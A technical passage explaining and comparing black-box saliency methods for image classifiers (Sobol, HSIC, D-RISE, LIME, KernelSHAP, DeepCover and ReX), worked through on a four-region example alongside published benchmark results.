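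To estimate total indices, the program draws two lists of N masks, P and Q. For each region i it makes a third list R, which copies P but takes the state of region i from Q. Mask number j in P and mask number j in R then differ at most in region i, and the estimate is

Tᵢ ≈ Σ ( f(Pⱼ) − f(Rⱼ) )² / ( 2N · Var(f) ).

The factor of 2 is needed because the expected squared difference between two independent draws is twice their variance. Fel and colleagues draw the masks from a quasi-random sequence, which covers the possible masks more evenly than ordinary random numbers do. They also let mask values take any value from 0 to 1, so a region can be partly dimmed. The four-region example uses only 0 and 1.

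With d regions, the scheme takes N · (d + 2) queries. Fel and colleagues used N = 32 and an 11 by 11 grid, which takes 32 × 123 = 3,936 queries, about half the 8,000 that RISE uses. The time per image fell from 13.2 to 6.4 seconds.

They also measured how quickly each method's ranking settles. For 500 ImageNet photographs and a 7 by 7 grid, they compared each method's early rankings with its own ranking after 10,000 queries. The rank correlation was 0.8 for Sobol and 0.65 for RISE after 1,000 queries, and 0.97 and 0.73 after 7,000. These figures measure the stability of each ranking, not its correctness. In a test that hides the top-ranked pixels first, Sobol with only 492 queries did worse on ResNet50 than RISE with 8,000.

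Sobol indices are based on variance, so a high index means that a region affects the class score, but not whether it raises or lowers it. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the cat may get a high index for "dog" because hiding the cat makes the classifier more confident in "dog". Fel and colleagues offer a signed version that multiplies each index by +1 if hiding that region alone lowers the class score, and by −1 if hiding it raises the score. They recommend this version for images with several kinds of object.

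Because the signed scores take their sign from the sliding-window method, they also miss regions that have no effect when hidden alone. In the four-region example, hiding any one region doesn't change the classifier's output. The sign of 0 is usually taken as 0, so all four signed scores would be 0.

### HSIC: dependence between a region and the answer

*Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) replaces the variance with a measure of statistical dependence, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). If the class score is independent of whether a region is visible, the region is unimportant. Stronger dependence gives the region a higher importance score.

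HSIC compares pairs of queries. Let u be the state of the region (visible or hidden) and y the class score in one query, and u′ and y′ the same quantities in another. A function k(u, u′) measures how similar the two states are. In the simplest case it is 1 if they are equal and 0 if not. A second function l(y, y′) is close to 1 for similar class scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Then

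HSIC = E[k · l] + E[k] · E[l] − 2 · E[ k̄(u) · l̄(y) ],

where k̄(u) is the average similarity of u to the states in all other queries, and l̄(y) is the same for class scores. The value is large when queries that agree on the region also tend to have similar class scores, and zero when the two kinds of similarity are unrelated.

From n queries the program fills two tables of n by n numbers. K holds the similarity of the region's state for every pair of queries, and L holds the similarity of the class scores. The estimate is

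HSIC ≈ tr(K · H · L · H) / (n − 1)²,

where H is a fixed table that subtracts row and column averages, and tr adds up the diagonal. The program repeats the calculation for each region with a new K but the same L, so one set of queries is enough for all regions.

HSIC is faster than Sobol indices because it needs n queries rather than n · (d + 2) for the same order of estimation error. Novello and colleagues used a 7 by 7 grid, binary masks, and Latin hypercube sampling, which balances the draws for each region. On ResNet50, the fast version used 764 queries and took 0.96 seconds per image, and the accurate version used 1,536 and took 1.67 seconds. RISE took 8.4 seconds and Sobol took 5.3.

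HSIC's advantage over Sobol comes partly from grid size. Sobol's usual 3,936 queries are for an 11 by 11 grid, and on a 7 by 7 grid the same formula gives 32 × 51 = 1,632. But when Novello and colleagues ran all three methods on a 7 by 7 grid and compared early rankings with later ones, HSIC's rankings still stabilized much faster than those of the other two.

When the answer is either yes or no and each region is visible half the time, HSIC is proportional to the squared difference between the average answer with the region visible and the average with it hidden. The squared difference is 0.75² for C, 0.25² for A and B, and 0 for D, so C scores nine times as high as A or B.

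| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RISE | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Sobol, first-order | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Sobol, total | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0 |
| HSIC, scaled so that A is 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 |

HSIC and the first-order Sobol index are proportional to each other here, and both depend on the same differences as RISE. With unlimited queries and yes-or-no answers, RISE and HSIC would rank the regions in the same order unless some region counted against the label. In practice HSIC differs because it converges with fewer queries and because, for graded class scores, it responds to changes in their spread as well as their average.

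The total Sobol index is the only score in the table that includes combinations. A's total Sobol index is a third of C's, while its HSIC is a ninth of C's. The difference would be extreme for a classifier that kept the label only when exactly one of two regions was visible, because each region would have an HSIC of 0 and a total Sobol index of 1.

Novello and colleagues can isolate the effect of combining two regions by computing their joint HSIC and subtracting each region's own score. This requires a suitable k, which they derive for masks that show each region half the time. In a photograph of a puma, the two sides of the whiskers scored 9.2 as a pair, while the best single patch, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. They picked such images as illustrations and note that not all images have significant pairs.

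In the four-region example, the pairs AB, AC and BC would each score 0.5 on the scale where A scores 1. The squared measure therefore doesn't distinguish A and B, which need each other, from A and C, which are partial substitutes.

### Object detectors

An object detector returns many candidate boxes, so it has no single class score to use as the weight of a mask. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, solve this with D-RISE, which keeps the masks of RISE and changes the weight. The user first picks a target, meaning a box and a label. For every box that the detector proposes on a masked copy, the program multiplies three numbers:

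- the overlap between the proposed box and the target box, as a fraction of the area they cover together
- the similarity between their class probabilities
- the detector's confidence that the proposed box contains any object at all, if the detector reports one.

The mask's weight is the highest product among all the proposals. With an overlap of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.5, the weight would be 0.36. A low value for any factor makes the product low, so a box in the right place with the wrong label gets a low score.

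The target can be an object that the detector missed. For one missed backpack, the map still highlighted the straps, which suggests that the detector had picked up some of the evidence. The researchers used 5,000 masks on a 16 by 16 grid in most of their examples, and one image took about 70 seconds with the detector YOLOv3 and 170 with Faster R-CNN. HSIC can use the same kind of weight. On the newer YOLOv4, Novello and colleagues report 34 seconds per image for HSIC and 155 for D-RISE.

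### What later work has improved

Several later methods change the shape of the hidden parts. Sakowicz replaces the square cells with irregular polygons and rejects masks that hide or show everything. These changes improved the maps modestly but consistently in tests that add or remove the top-ranked pixels. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) extends MFPP, a relative of RISE that hides image segments of several sizes, to object detectors. For vision transformers, Transformer Input Sampling keeps subsets of tokens instead of pixels. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), this improves patch-level localisation but requires access to the tokens.

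*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) proposes RISE+, which weights each masked copy by both its class score and an estimate of how normal the copy looks. To address missingness bias, it gives less weight to copies that look less like photographs. The map then also depends on the accuracy of the normality estimate.

The largest gains have come from choosing masks based on the results of earlier queries. RISE, Sobol and HSIC all draw their masks before the first query. A greedy search instead starts with everything hidden and, at each step, reveals the region that raises the class score most. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, found that search methods of this kind rank regions much better than RISE and HSIC in tests that add the top-ranked regions first. With 64 regions, the greedy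 search takes about 4,100 queries, which is no more than RISE usually takes.

Averaging still has one advantage over the plain greedy search. In the four-region example, the search picks C first, and C alone restores the label. No further region can raise the score, so A, B and D are tied. Averaging ranks A and B above D because it includes masks that hide C.

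## Scoring regions by fitting a simple model

The masks and class scores can also serve as data for a regression. The observer looks for a simple formula that predicts a masked copy's class score from the regions it shows. The usual formula starts from a constant and adds a fixed amount for each visible region:

g(z) = β₀ + β₁ · z₁ + … + β_d · z_d,

where d is the number of regions and zᵢ is the mask's value for region i. The coefficient βᵢ becomes the importance score of region i and of every pixel in it. LIME and KernelSHAP both use this formula. They differ mainly in how much each masked copy counts in the fit.

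### LIME step by step

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe the default procedure of the LIME program for images:

1. A segmentation program called quickshift cuts the image into regions of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. In their experiments it made about 60 regions per image.
2. LIME draws 1,000 masks. Each region is visible with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and the average colour of a region replaces it when it is hidden.
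3. LIME queries the classifier on every masked copy.
4. Each copy gets a weight, which is higher the closer the copy is to the original.
5. LIME fits the formula to the weighted class scores.
6. It displays the regions with the largest positive coefficients, usually five.

The fit chooses the coefficients that minimise

Σ π(zₙ) · ( f(zₙ) − g(zₙ) )² + penalty,

where π(zₙ) is the weight of copy n. The penalty keeps the formula simple. In the original method, Ribeiro and colleagues let only K regions have a coefficient other than zero. They pick these regions with the Lasso, a kind of regression that sets small coefficients to exactly zero, and then fit the coefficients again by ordinary least squares. The default that Garreau and Mardaoui describe is ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared coefficients. It shrinks coefficients without removing any, so the explanation is sparse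 only because the program displays five regions.

The default weighting function is

π(z) = exp( −D(z)² / (2ν²) ), with D(z) = 1 − √(share of regions visible) and ν = 0.25.

A copy with 90% of its regions visible gets a weight of 0.98, one with 50% visible gets 0.50, and one with 10% visible gets 0.02.

In one example from Ribeiro and colleagues, Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" 32% and "acoustic guitar" 24% for a picture of an acoustic guitar. LIME's regions for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have, so the mistake looked reasonable.

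They also deliberately trained a bad classifier, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to predict "wolf" whenever a photograph contained snow. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment shows that people can find a fault from highlighted regions, but it had no comparison group that saw a different kind of heat map, and few real faults are this obvious.

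### What the coefficients describe

LIME's scores describe the fitted formula, so they describe the classifier only to the extent that the formula predicts the classifier's class scores. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) therefore calls LIME a two-stage procedure, which first approximates the classifier and then interprets the approximation. Chockler and colleagues object that LIME never tests the highlighted regions on the classifier itself.

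An observer can at least check the approximation. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the formula fits the masked copies. The usual measure is

R² = 1 − (weighted squared error of the formula) / (weighted variance of the class scores).

R² is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a formula that does no better than a constant. Computing R² on fresh masked copies is safer, because a formula with 60 coefficients can partly fit the noise in the copies it was fitted to.

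In the four-region example, an unweighted fit to all 16 masks gives coefficients of 0.75 for C, 0.25 each for A and B, and 0 for D, with a constant of 0. The formula predicts 0.75 for C alone, 0.5 for A and B together, and 1.25 for the full image, but the correct value is 1 in all three cases. R² is 11/15, or about 0.73, which is also the sum of the first-order Sobol indices. An additive formula has no term for combinations of regions, so it cannot represent that A is useful only together with B.

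Even a more flexible formula cannot explain some behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone is in every region, so a list of which regions are visible and which are hidden cannot capture it.

### The link to random-mask averaging

The unweighted coefficients in the example are the RISE scores minus the average class score with the region hidden. This match with averaging is general. Suppose that each region is visible with probability v, independently of the others, and that every copy has the same weight. For independent regions, the least-squares coefficient is the covariance of the class score and the region's state, divided by the variance of that state:

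βᵢ = ( E[f · zᵢ] − v · E[f] ) / ( v · (1 − v) ).

The RISE score is S(i) = E[f | zᵢ = 1], which equals E[f · zᵢ] / v. Replacing E[f · zᵢ] with v · S(i) and cancelling v gives βᵢ = (S(i) − E[f]) / (1 − v), or

S(i) = E[f] + (1 − v) · βᵢ.

The averaged score is therefore a constant plus (1 − v) times the linear coefficient, so the two methods rank the regions in the same order. This gives 0.625 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 1 for C and 0.625 + 0 = 0.625 for D. Garreau and Mardaoui derive the same relation for v = 1/2 in the limit where LIME's closeness weights become equal.

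Closeness weights can change the order of the regions. Suppose a photograph of a car has four regions: two wheels and the two halves of a badge. The class score gets 0.5 if at least one wheel is visible and 0.5 more if both halves of the badge are visible. At visibility v, a wheel affects the score only when the other wheel is hidden, so its coefficient is 0.5 · (1 − v). Half a badge affects the score only when the other half is visible, so its coefficient is 0.5 · v. With v = 1/2 and no weights, all four regions tie at 0.25. LIME's default weights favour copies that show more of the image, so each half of the badge scores 0.18 higher than each wheel.

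LIME weights each copy by its closeness to the original image, which depends only on how many regions are visible. Garreau and Mardaoui's general formula then implies that LIME's coefficients rank the regions in the same order as a weighted average of the classifier's scores over the copies that show each region. RISE would therefore rank the regions in the same order as LIME if it used the same weights.

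The derivation also assumes unlimited queries and independent regions. In a sample of 1,000 masks, two regions may be visible together unusually often by chance. Only regression corrects for this, so regression and averaging can rank the regions differently. RISE's smooth masks violate the independence assumption because they show and hide neighbouring pixels together. A Lasso fit also gives every region outside the chosen K a coefficient of zero, which creates ties that averaging would not.

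### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among the players who earned it together. Here the regions are the players and the class score is the payout. All regions start hidden and are revealed one at a time in a random order. A region's marginal contribution is the change in the class score when it appears, and its Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders.

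Many orders have the same regions before region i, so the average can run over sets instead:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! · [ f(S and i) − f(S) ],

where S runs over all sets of regions without i, and |S| is the number of regions in S. There are |S|! ways to order the regions before i and (d − |S| − 1)! ways to order those after it, out of d! orders in total.

In the four-region example, D never changes the answer, so only the order of A, B and C matters. C restores the label when it arrives first or second, which happens in four of the six orders. In the other two, C arrives last, and the second region to arrive restores the label. That region is A in one order and B in the other. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for C, 1/6 each for A and B, and 0 for D.

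Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argue for these values by listing properties that scores from an additive formula should have:

- Local accuracy: the constant plus all the scores equals the class score of the original image.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the original input gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if the classifier changes so that a region contributes at least as much as before to every combination, its score does not fall.

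Missingness places no constraint on the scores for photographs, because every region is present in the original. Local accuracy, however, distinguishes the methods. If the constant is the class score with everything hidden, the region scores must add up to the difference in class score between the full image and the baseline image. The Shapley values in the example add up to 1, as required, while the coefficients of the unweighted fit add up to 1.25.

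Shapley values are the only scores that have all three properties and also satisfy symmetry, which requires two regions with identical effects to get identical scores. Lundberg and Lee state that the three properties are enough and regard symmetry as redundant, but scoring regions by their marginal contributions in a single fixed order is a counterexample. If A always comes first, then B, C and D, the marginal contributions are 0 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C and D. These scores have all three properties but are unfair to A and C.

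The result also depends on how regions are hidden. Lundberg and Lee define f(S) as the expected output given the visible features, but in practice a program fills the hidden regions with a baseline. Sarpong and Commey write that the definition of f(S) is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. A blurred baseline and a black one define different games, each with its own correct Shapley values.

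### KernelSHAP: Shapley values by regression

Sixty regions have 2 to the power of 60 masks and far more orders of arrival, so nobody can compute the exact average for a typical photograph. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates it with the same linear formula as LIME but without a penalty. A mask that shows k of the d regions gets the weight

π(z) = (d − 1) / ( C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ),

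where C(d, k) is the number of masks that show exactly k regions. The weight is infinite when everything is hidden or everything is visible. The program therefore fits those two images exactly, as *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) sets out: the constant equals f with everything hidden, and the constant plus all the coefficients equals f for the full image. With all the other masks included, the regression then returns the exact Shapley values. *shapr* (2025) credits this equivalence to Charnes and three co-authors in 1988 as well as to Lundberg and Lee.

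For four regions, the weights of a single mask are as follows.

| Regions visible | LIME's default weight | KernelSHAP weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | exact fit |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | exact fit |

LIME relies mostly on nearly complete images. KernelSHAP gives nearly empty images the same weight as nearly complete ones, and gives the least weight to masks in the middle. Fitted to all 16 masks of the example, without a penalty, the methods produce these scores:

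| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear fit without weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Linear fit with LIME's default weights | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.56 | −0.01 |
| Shapley values | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0 |

All three fits rank C first and D last. D never affects the classifier, but it gets a small negative score with LIME's weights. The states of different regions are no longer independent under these weights, so some of the additive formula's error ends up in D's score.

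With many regions, KernelSHAP draws a random sample of masks. Including each mask's opposite as well, as *shapr* describes, greatly reduces the random error for a given number of queries. The opposite mask hides the regions that the original shows and shows the ones it hides.

### Choosing the neighbourhood

Shapley values are easier to compare with LIME when described in terms of a region's unweighted coefficient, which depends on the visibility v. The region's Shapley value is the average of that coefficient over all v from 0 to 1. In the four-region example, C's coefficient is 1 − v², which averages 2/3, and A's is v · (1 − v), which averages 1/6. Shapley values remove the need to choose a visibility, but they weight all visibilities equally, so much of the evidence comes from images that are almost entirely baseline, where missingness bias is likely to be severe.

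LIME's weights are meant to keep the explanation local, so that it describes how the classifier behaves near the original image. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) argues that they fail to do this. LIME hides about half of the regions in most copies, which leaves few copies close to the original for the weights to favor.

Tan and colleagues also trace LIME's instability to its weights. In one example, two runs with different random seeds and 16,384 queries each gave explanations that overlapped by less than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and R² was close to zero. Their analysis uses the weight exp(−h/σ²), where h is the number of hidden regions and σ is 0.25. If an image has 20 regions, a copy with half of them hidden has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, and a copy with only one hidden has a weight of about 10⁻⁷. With weights this small, the penalty dominates the fit and pushes all the coefficients towards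 zero, so the ranking is largely noise.

This diagnosis depends on how the program measures distance. The default weighting function that Garreau and Mardaoui describe also has a width of 0.25, but it gives a half-hidden copy a weight of 0.50, which is more than enough to fit the model. Anyone reporting LIME results should therefore state the distance measure as well as the width.

Tan and colleagues' remedy is to build closeness into the masks. Their weight is a product with one factor for each hidden region, so the weighted fit has the same solution, up to the strength of the penalty, as an unweighted fit to masks in which each region is visible with probability

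v = 1 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²)).

With σ = 1, v is 0.73. The fit converges with far fewer queries because none go to copies that get almost no weight. The equation also links the fit to averaging again, since RISE with independent regions and the same v would rank the regions in the same order. The setting σ = 0.25 is extreme, because the program would then hide a region only about once in nine million draws.

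A neighbourhood can also be too wide. If a classifier fails to recognise the label in almost every half-hidden copy, nearly all the class scores are close to zero and there is little variation for the regression to fit. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) links such unbalanced scores to poor explanations and recommends plotting the class scores against the number of hidden regions. This plot requires no further queries.

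### When the regions do not fit the evidence

LIME scores whole regions and never subdivides them, so a region that contains both a tumour and healthy tissue gets a single score. Using smaller regions can make LIME understate the importance of a shape that spans several of them. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a simple program that outputs 1 only when every pixel of a certain shape is lit. If the shape lies within one region, LIME gives that region a coefficient of 1 and all others 0. If the shape is spread over m regions, each gets about 1/2^(m−1) when the closeness weights are nearly equal. With five regions that is 0.06 each, or 0.31 in total, although hiding any one of them destroys the shape. Shapley values would give each of the five 0.2. Smaller regions also mean more coefficients to estimate, and *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) shows that a fixed number of queries eventually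 provides too little information.

By default, LIME hides a region by filling it with the region's own average colour. Segmentation programs are designed to find regions of uniform colour, and hiding a perfectly uniform region this way leaves the image unchanged, so the region's coefficient tends to zero. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that this can happen even when the region matters for the prediction.

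Both problems appear in Blake and colleagues' comparison, which used brain scans from 110 patients with low-grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour. The researchers compared the area that each tool selected with a radiologist's outline of the tumour, using the 1,252 image slices in which a classifier had correctly found one. Their basic measure was the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. A second measure, the penalised Dice coefficient, also accounts for the distance between the two areas and their difference in size.

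| Tool | Dice | Penalised Dice | Separate areas per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.16 | 0.28 | 2.4 |
| RISE | 0.10 | 0.33 | 2.6 |
| SHAP | 0.27 | 0.33 | 12.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 0.41 | 9.1 |
| ReX | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.5 |

Blake and colleagues blame LIME's result partly on its regions, which numbered about 40 per scan and were generally larger than the relevant anatomy and unrelated to it. The average-colour fill also made the masked copies too similar, because brain scans are fairly uniform. But in a few cases the segmentation helped LIME trace part of a tumour's irregular outline, which the other tools almost never did.

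The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of segmentation. RISE uses no segmentation and had an even lower Dice coefficient, and the comparison didn't include LIME with regions designed for brains. The version of SHAP tested estimates contributions for groups of pixels, and differs from KernelSHAP with the same regions. Blake and colleagues also develop ReX, the tool that ranked first. The tools were scored against a radiologist's outline of the tumour, but this classifier sometimes treated eyeballs as signs of a tumour, so a tool that correctly highlighted an eyeball would have received a lower score.

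Colour-based segmentation can also fail on ordinary photographs. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports failures on zebra stripes, noisy images and partly covered objects, and lets the user draw the regions by hand. This can help a specialist who knows which structures matter, but the explanation can then highlight only the regions the specialist thought to draw.

### Regions from segmentation models

A more recent approach gets the regions from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) introduces DSEG-LIME, which uses Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects and their parts in almost any photograph. The method discards segments of fewer than 500 pixels, arranges overlapping ones in a tree, with a car, for example, placed above its doors and windshield, and assigns leftover pixels to the nearest segment.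 LIME then scores the large segments. If the user wants more detail, the method splits the most important segments into their parts and scores those too.

Knab and colleagues compared these regions with those of four conventional segmentation programs on 100 ImageNet photographs, with EfficientNetB4 as the classifier. They set the conventional programs to produce a similar number of regions, about 21 per image. Each explanation contained up to three top-scoring regions.

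| Source of regions | Hiding the explanation changes the label | The explanation alone keeps the label | Share of image | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment Anything | 72 of 100 | 77 of 100 | 17% | 28.5 |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 15% | 16.1 |
| Quickshift | 33 | 68 | 12% | 28.6 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 | 12% | 15.9 |
| Watershed | 44 | 79 | 12% | 15.7 |

The first column of results shows the clearest gain. When Segment Anything outlines an object as one region, LIME can hide the whole object at once, whereas a conventional program may split a dog into several regions and leave enough of them visible to keep the label. Part of the gain may come from hiding more of the image, since the Segment Anything explanations were also the largest. Watershed's explanations were slightly better at keeping the label when shown alone, and they covered a smaller area. Replacing LIME's regression with one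 of three improved versions changed these two results far less than replacing the regions did.

In a user study, 87 people rated explanations of 20 of the photographs from 1 to 5. Segment Anything's regions averaged 4.16, and those from the best conventional program averaged 3.25. The participants judged how well each explanation matched their understanding of the predicted label, so a clean outline of a dog scores well even if the classifier relied on the grass. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that intuitive explanations may not reflect how a classifier works. They also expect their method to lose its advantage, and perhaps do worse than conventional segmentation, when finding meaningful regions takes specialist knowledge.

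## Scoring pixels by causal responsibility

Averaging and regression both score a region by how much it raises the class score across many masked copies. Another group of methods uses only whether each copy keeps the original label, so these methods also work with label-only access. They give a pixel a high score if it takes part in combinations of pixels that preserve the label. The first method of this kind came from software testing, and its successor, ReX, draws on the theory of causation.

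### Fault localisation

When a program has a bug, some of its tests pass and others fail. A testing tool can record which lines of code ran in each test and give every line a suspiciousness score. Lines that run in most of the failing tests and few of the passing ones score highest. Engineers call this spectrum-based fault localisation, and researchers have published more than a hundred formulas for the score.

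Sun, Chockler and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks Using Spectrum-Based Fault Localization*, applied the technique to images, with pixels in place of lines of code and masked copies in place of tests. Their program was at first called Protozoa. It became DeepCover in the version for the 2020 European Conference on Computer Vision, *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization*. For each pixel, the program sorts the masked copies into four groups and counts them:

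| | Label kept | Label lost |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel visible | a | b |
| Pixel hidden | c | d |

DeepCover offers four formulas for turning these counts into a score. One of them, the Ochiai formula, goes back to a 1957 study of fish in Japanese waters:

score = a / √( (a + c) · (a + b) ).

Here a + c is the number of copies that keep the label, and a + b is the number that show the pixel. A pixel gets the top score of 1 if the copies that show it are exactly the copies that keep the label.

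In the four-region example, ten of the 16 masks keep the label, and each region is visible in eight of the 16. C is visible in eight of the ten, so its score is 8/√80, or 0.89. A and B are each visible in six, which gives 0.67, and D is visible in five, which gives 0.56.

Taken literally, the published definitions rank the pixels in the opposite order. In software, the formula gives higher scores to lines that run in failing tests, because the failure is what needs explaining. Sun and colleagues define the failing copies as those that lose the label, but still count the pixels visible in them, so D scores 0.43, A and B 0.29, and C 0. DeepCover could hardly have produced its good results with an inverted ranking, so the mistake is probably in the text, not the program. A reimplementation needs to swap the two kinds of copy, as the formula above does, to get the intended order.

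With the roles swapped, the regions rank in the same order as under RISE. If all pixels are visible equally often, the Ochiai score depends only on a, and so does the RISE score when the answers are yes or no. The irrelevant region D therefore gets a positive score again. Tarantula, another of DeepCover's formulas, has a fixed neutral value of 0.5. It divides the share of label-keeping copies that show the pixel by the sum of that share and the share of label-losing copies that show it. D is visible in half of each group, so it scores 0.5, while C scores 1 and A and B score 0.64.

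DeepCover also adjusts how many pixels it hides, whereas RISE hides about half of every image. DeepCover hides a random selection of pixels, then hides slightly more in the next copy if the classifier still gave the original label and slightly fewer if it did not. About half of the copies should therefore keep the label, however sensitive the classifier is to masking, and the user doesn't have to find a suitable amount of masking by trial and error.

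To compare the tools, Sun and colleagues pasted part of a red panda into 1,000 other pictures, which two classifiers then labelled "red panda". They counted a success when the overlap between a tool's top-ranked pixels and the pasted part was at least half of their combined area. DeepCover succeeded in 76.7% of the pictures and RISE in 55.8%. RISE matched the pasted part closely more often, with an overlap of at least 70% in 25.7% of the pictures, compared with 9.8% for DeepCover.

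Counting credits a region even for masks in which it made no difference, and better masks cannot fix this. In the example, six masks that keep the label show region A, but four of them also show C, which is enough by itself to keep the label. Those four masks account for most of A's score.

### Responsibility

ReX gives a pixel credit only for combinations that need it. The definition uses sufficient sets, but only minimal ones. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. Chockler and colleagues define a pixel's responsibility as

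1 / (size of the smallest minimal sufficient set that contains the pixel),

or 0 if no minimal sufficient set contains it.

The four-region example has two minimal sufficient sets, C alone and A with B. C therefore has a responsibility of 1, A and B have 1/2 each, and D has 0. The set of C and D also keeps the label, but it is not minimal because C keeps the label without D.

Unlike a RISE score, responsibility doesn't depend on how often the masks show a region, and it is exactly 0 for an irrelevant region. But it doesn't reflect how many sets a region belongs to. A region that forms a sufficient pair with any of ten others has a responsibility of 1/2, and so does a region that can form such a pair with only one other. Shapley values would usually differ between these two regions.

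Computing each pixel's responsibility exactly would require testing every mask, which is infeasible for a photograph. ReX instead computes responsibility for a few large rectangles, then divides those with high responsibility into smaller ones and repeats the calculation.

### How ReX builds its map

The default procedure in the 2026 paper has six steps:

1. Cut the image into four rectangles at random positions.
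2. Query the classifier on the combinations of visible rectangles. There are 15, not counting the one with nothing visible. One of the 15 is the whole image, whose label is already known, so 14 queries are enough.
3. Compute the responsibility of each rectangle.
4. Take a combination that keeps the label, cut its rectangles into four again, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for the new parts.
5. Stop when a part has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four parts have the same responsibility.
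6. Start again with a new random cut, 20 times in all, and average the results.

Step 4 needs care when the label depends on several rectangles together. Suppose the upper-left and lower-left rectangles are sufficient only as a pair. If ReX hid the lower one while testing parts of the upper one, the classifier would never return the label, and the queries would provide no information. ReX therefore keeps the lower rectangle fully visible while it divides the upper one, then does the reverse. The rectangle kept visible gains no extra responsibility while the other is being divided.

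A tie in step 5 often means that the cut was unhelpful. If the decisive object is in the middle of the picture and the classifier needs a piece of it from all four rectangles, each rectangle has a responsibility of 1/4. Equal scores don't distinguish one part of the image from another, so ReX moves on to another cut.

By default, ReX refines only the smallest-area combination that keeps the label. If A, B, C and D were equal rectangles, it would continue with C and ignore A and B for the rest of that start. A later start, which cuts the image in different places, could return to those areas. Users can set ReX to refine more combinations, but this requires more queries.

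ReX divides each rectangle's responsibility equally among its pixels before adding up the shares. A sufficient rectangle of 8 pixels contributes 0.125 to each pixel, while one of 10,000 pixels contributes 0.0001. This favours places where the search went deep, which is sensible because a small sufficient rectangle is more informative than a large one. But the totals no longer fit the definition of responsibility. A pixel with twice the total of another isn't twice as responsible, and only the order of the pixels has a clear use.

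The procedure needs no class scores, though ReX has an optional setting that weights responsibility by the classifier's confidence. The 2021 version used 50 random starts but was coarser, because it stopped when a rectangle's height or width fell below a tenth of the image's, or about 22 pixels in a 224-by-224 image.

### The occluded bus

Random starts matter most when the evidence is in several places. Chockler and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a person standing in front of the middle of a bus, which ResNet50 still labels "bus". The visible evidence lies on both sides of the person, so one compact patch might not capture it.

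After a single start, the map highlights roughly the right areas but is crude, because its edges follow the rectangles of one cut. A few more starts produce two peaks, one on each side of the person. After 100 starts, the strongest peak is around the rear tyre, and the other has become relatively weaker but is still visible.

Further queries suggest that the rear tyre dominates because it is enough by itself to produce the label "bus", whereas the front tyre seems to be enough only with a small piece of the rear one. The default setting may exaggerate this difference. If each start refines only the smallest combination that keeps the label, a tyre that is sufficient alone will often be chosen over evidence that is sufficient only in combination.

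The map sharpens because the average settles as the effects of individual cuts cancel out, but it isn't necessarily approaching the exact responsibilities, since an error that occurs with nearly every cut would remain however many starts are averaged. The map also depends on the classifier. In 2021, Chockler and colleagues ran their earlier program on an image of a partly hidden bus, using a network designed for such objects, and that map highlighted the front of the bus.

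### Counting visible parts or hidden parts

The 2026 paper contains two different ways of computing responsibility. Its definition counts the parts that must be visible. Its step-by-step procedure counts the parts that must be hidden, and gives a region the score

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other regions to hide so that the copy keeps its label but loses it when the region in question disappears too.

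This version is closer to Chockler and Halpern's original 2004 theory, which concerned causes in general. For example, if a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, every winning vote is decisive, so k is 0 and each of the winner's voters has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other voters must switch sides before any one vote is decisive, so k is 5 and each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

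In the four-region example, hiding any one region changes nothing, so k is at least 1. If the observer first hides A, the label depends on C, so C has k = 1 and scores 1/2. Hiding C first makes the label depend on both A and B, so each of them also scores 1/2. The procedure therefore cannot distinguish C, which is sufficient alone, from A and B, which are sufficient only together.

| What the method counts | A | B | C | D |
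|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible regions | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden regions, with the flip condition | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
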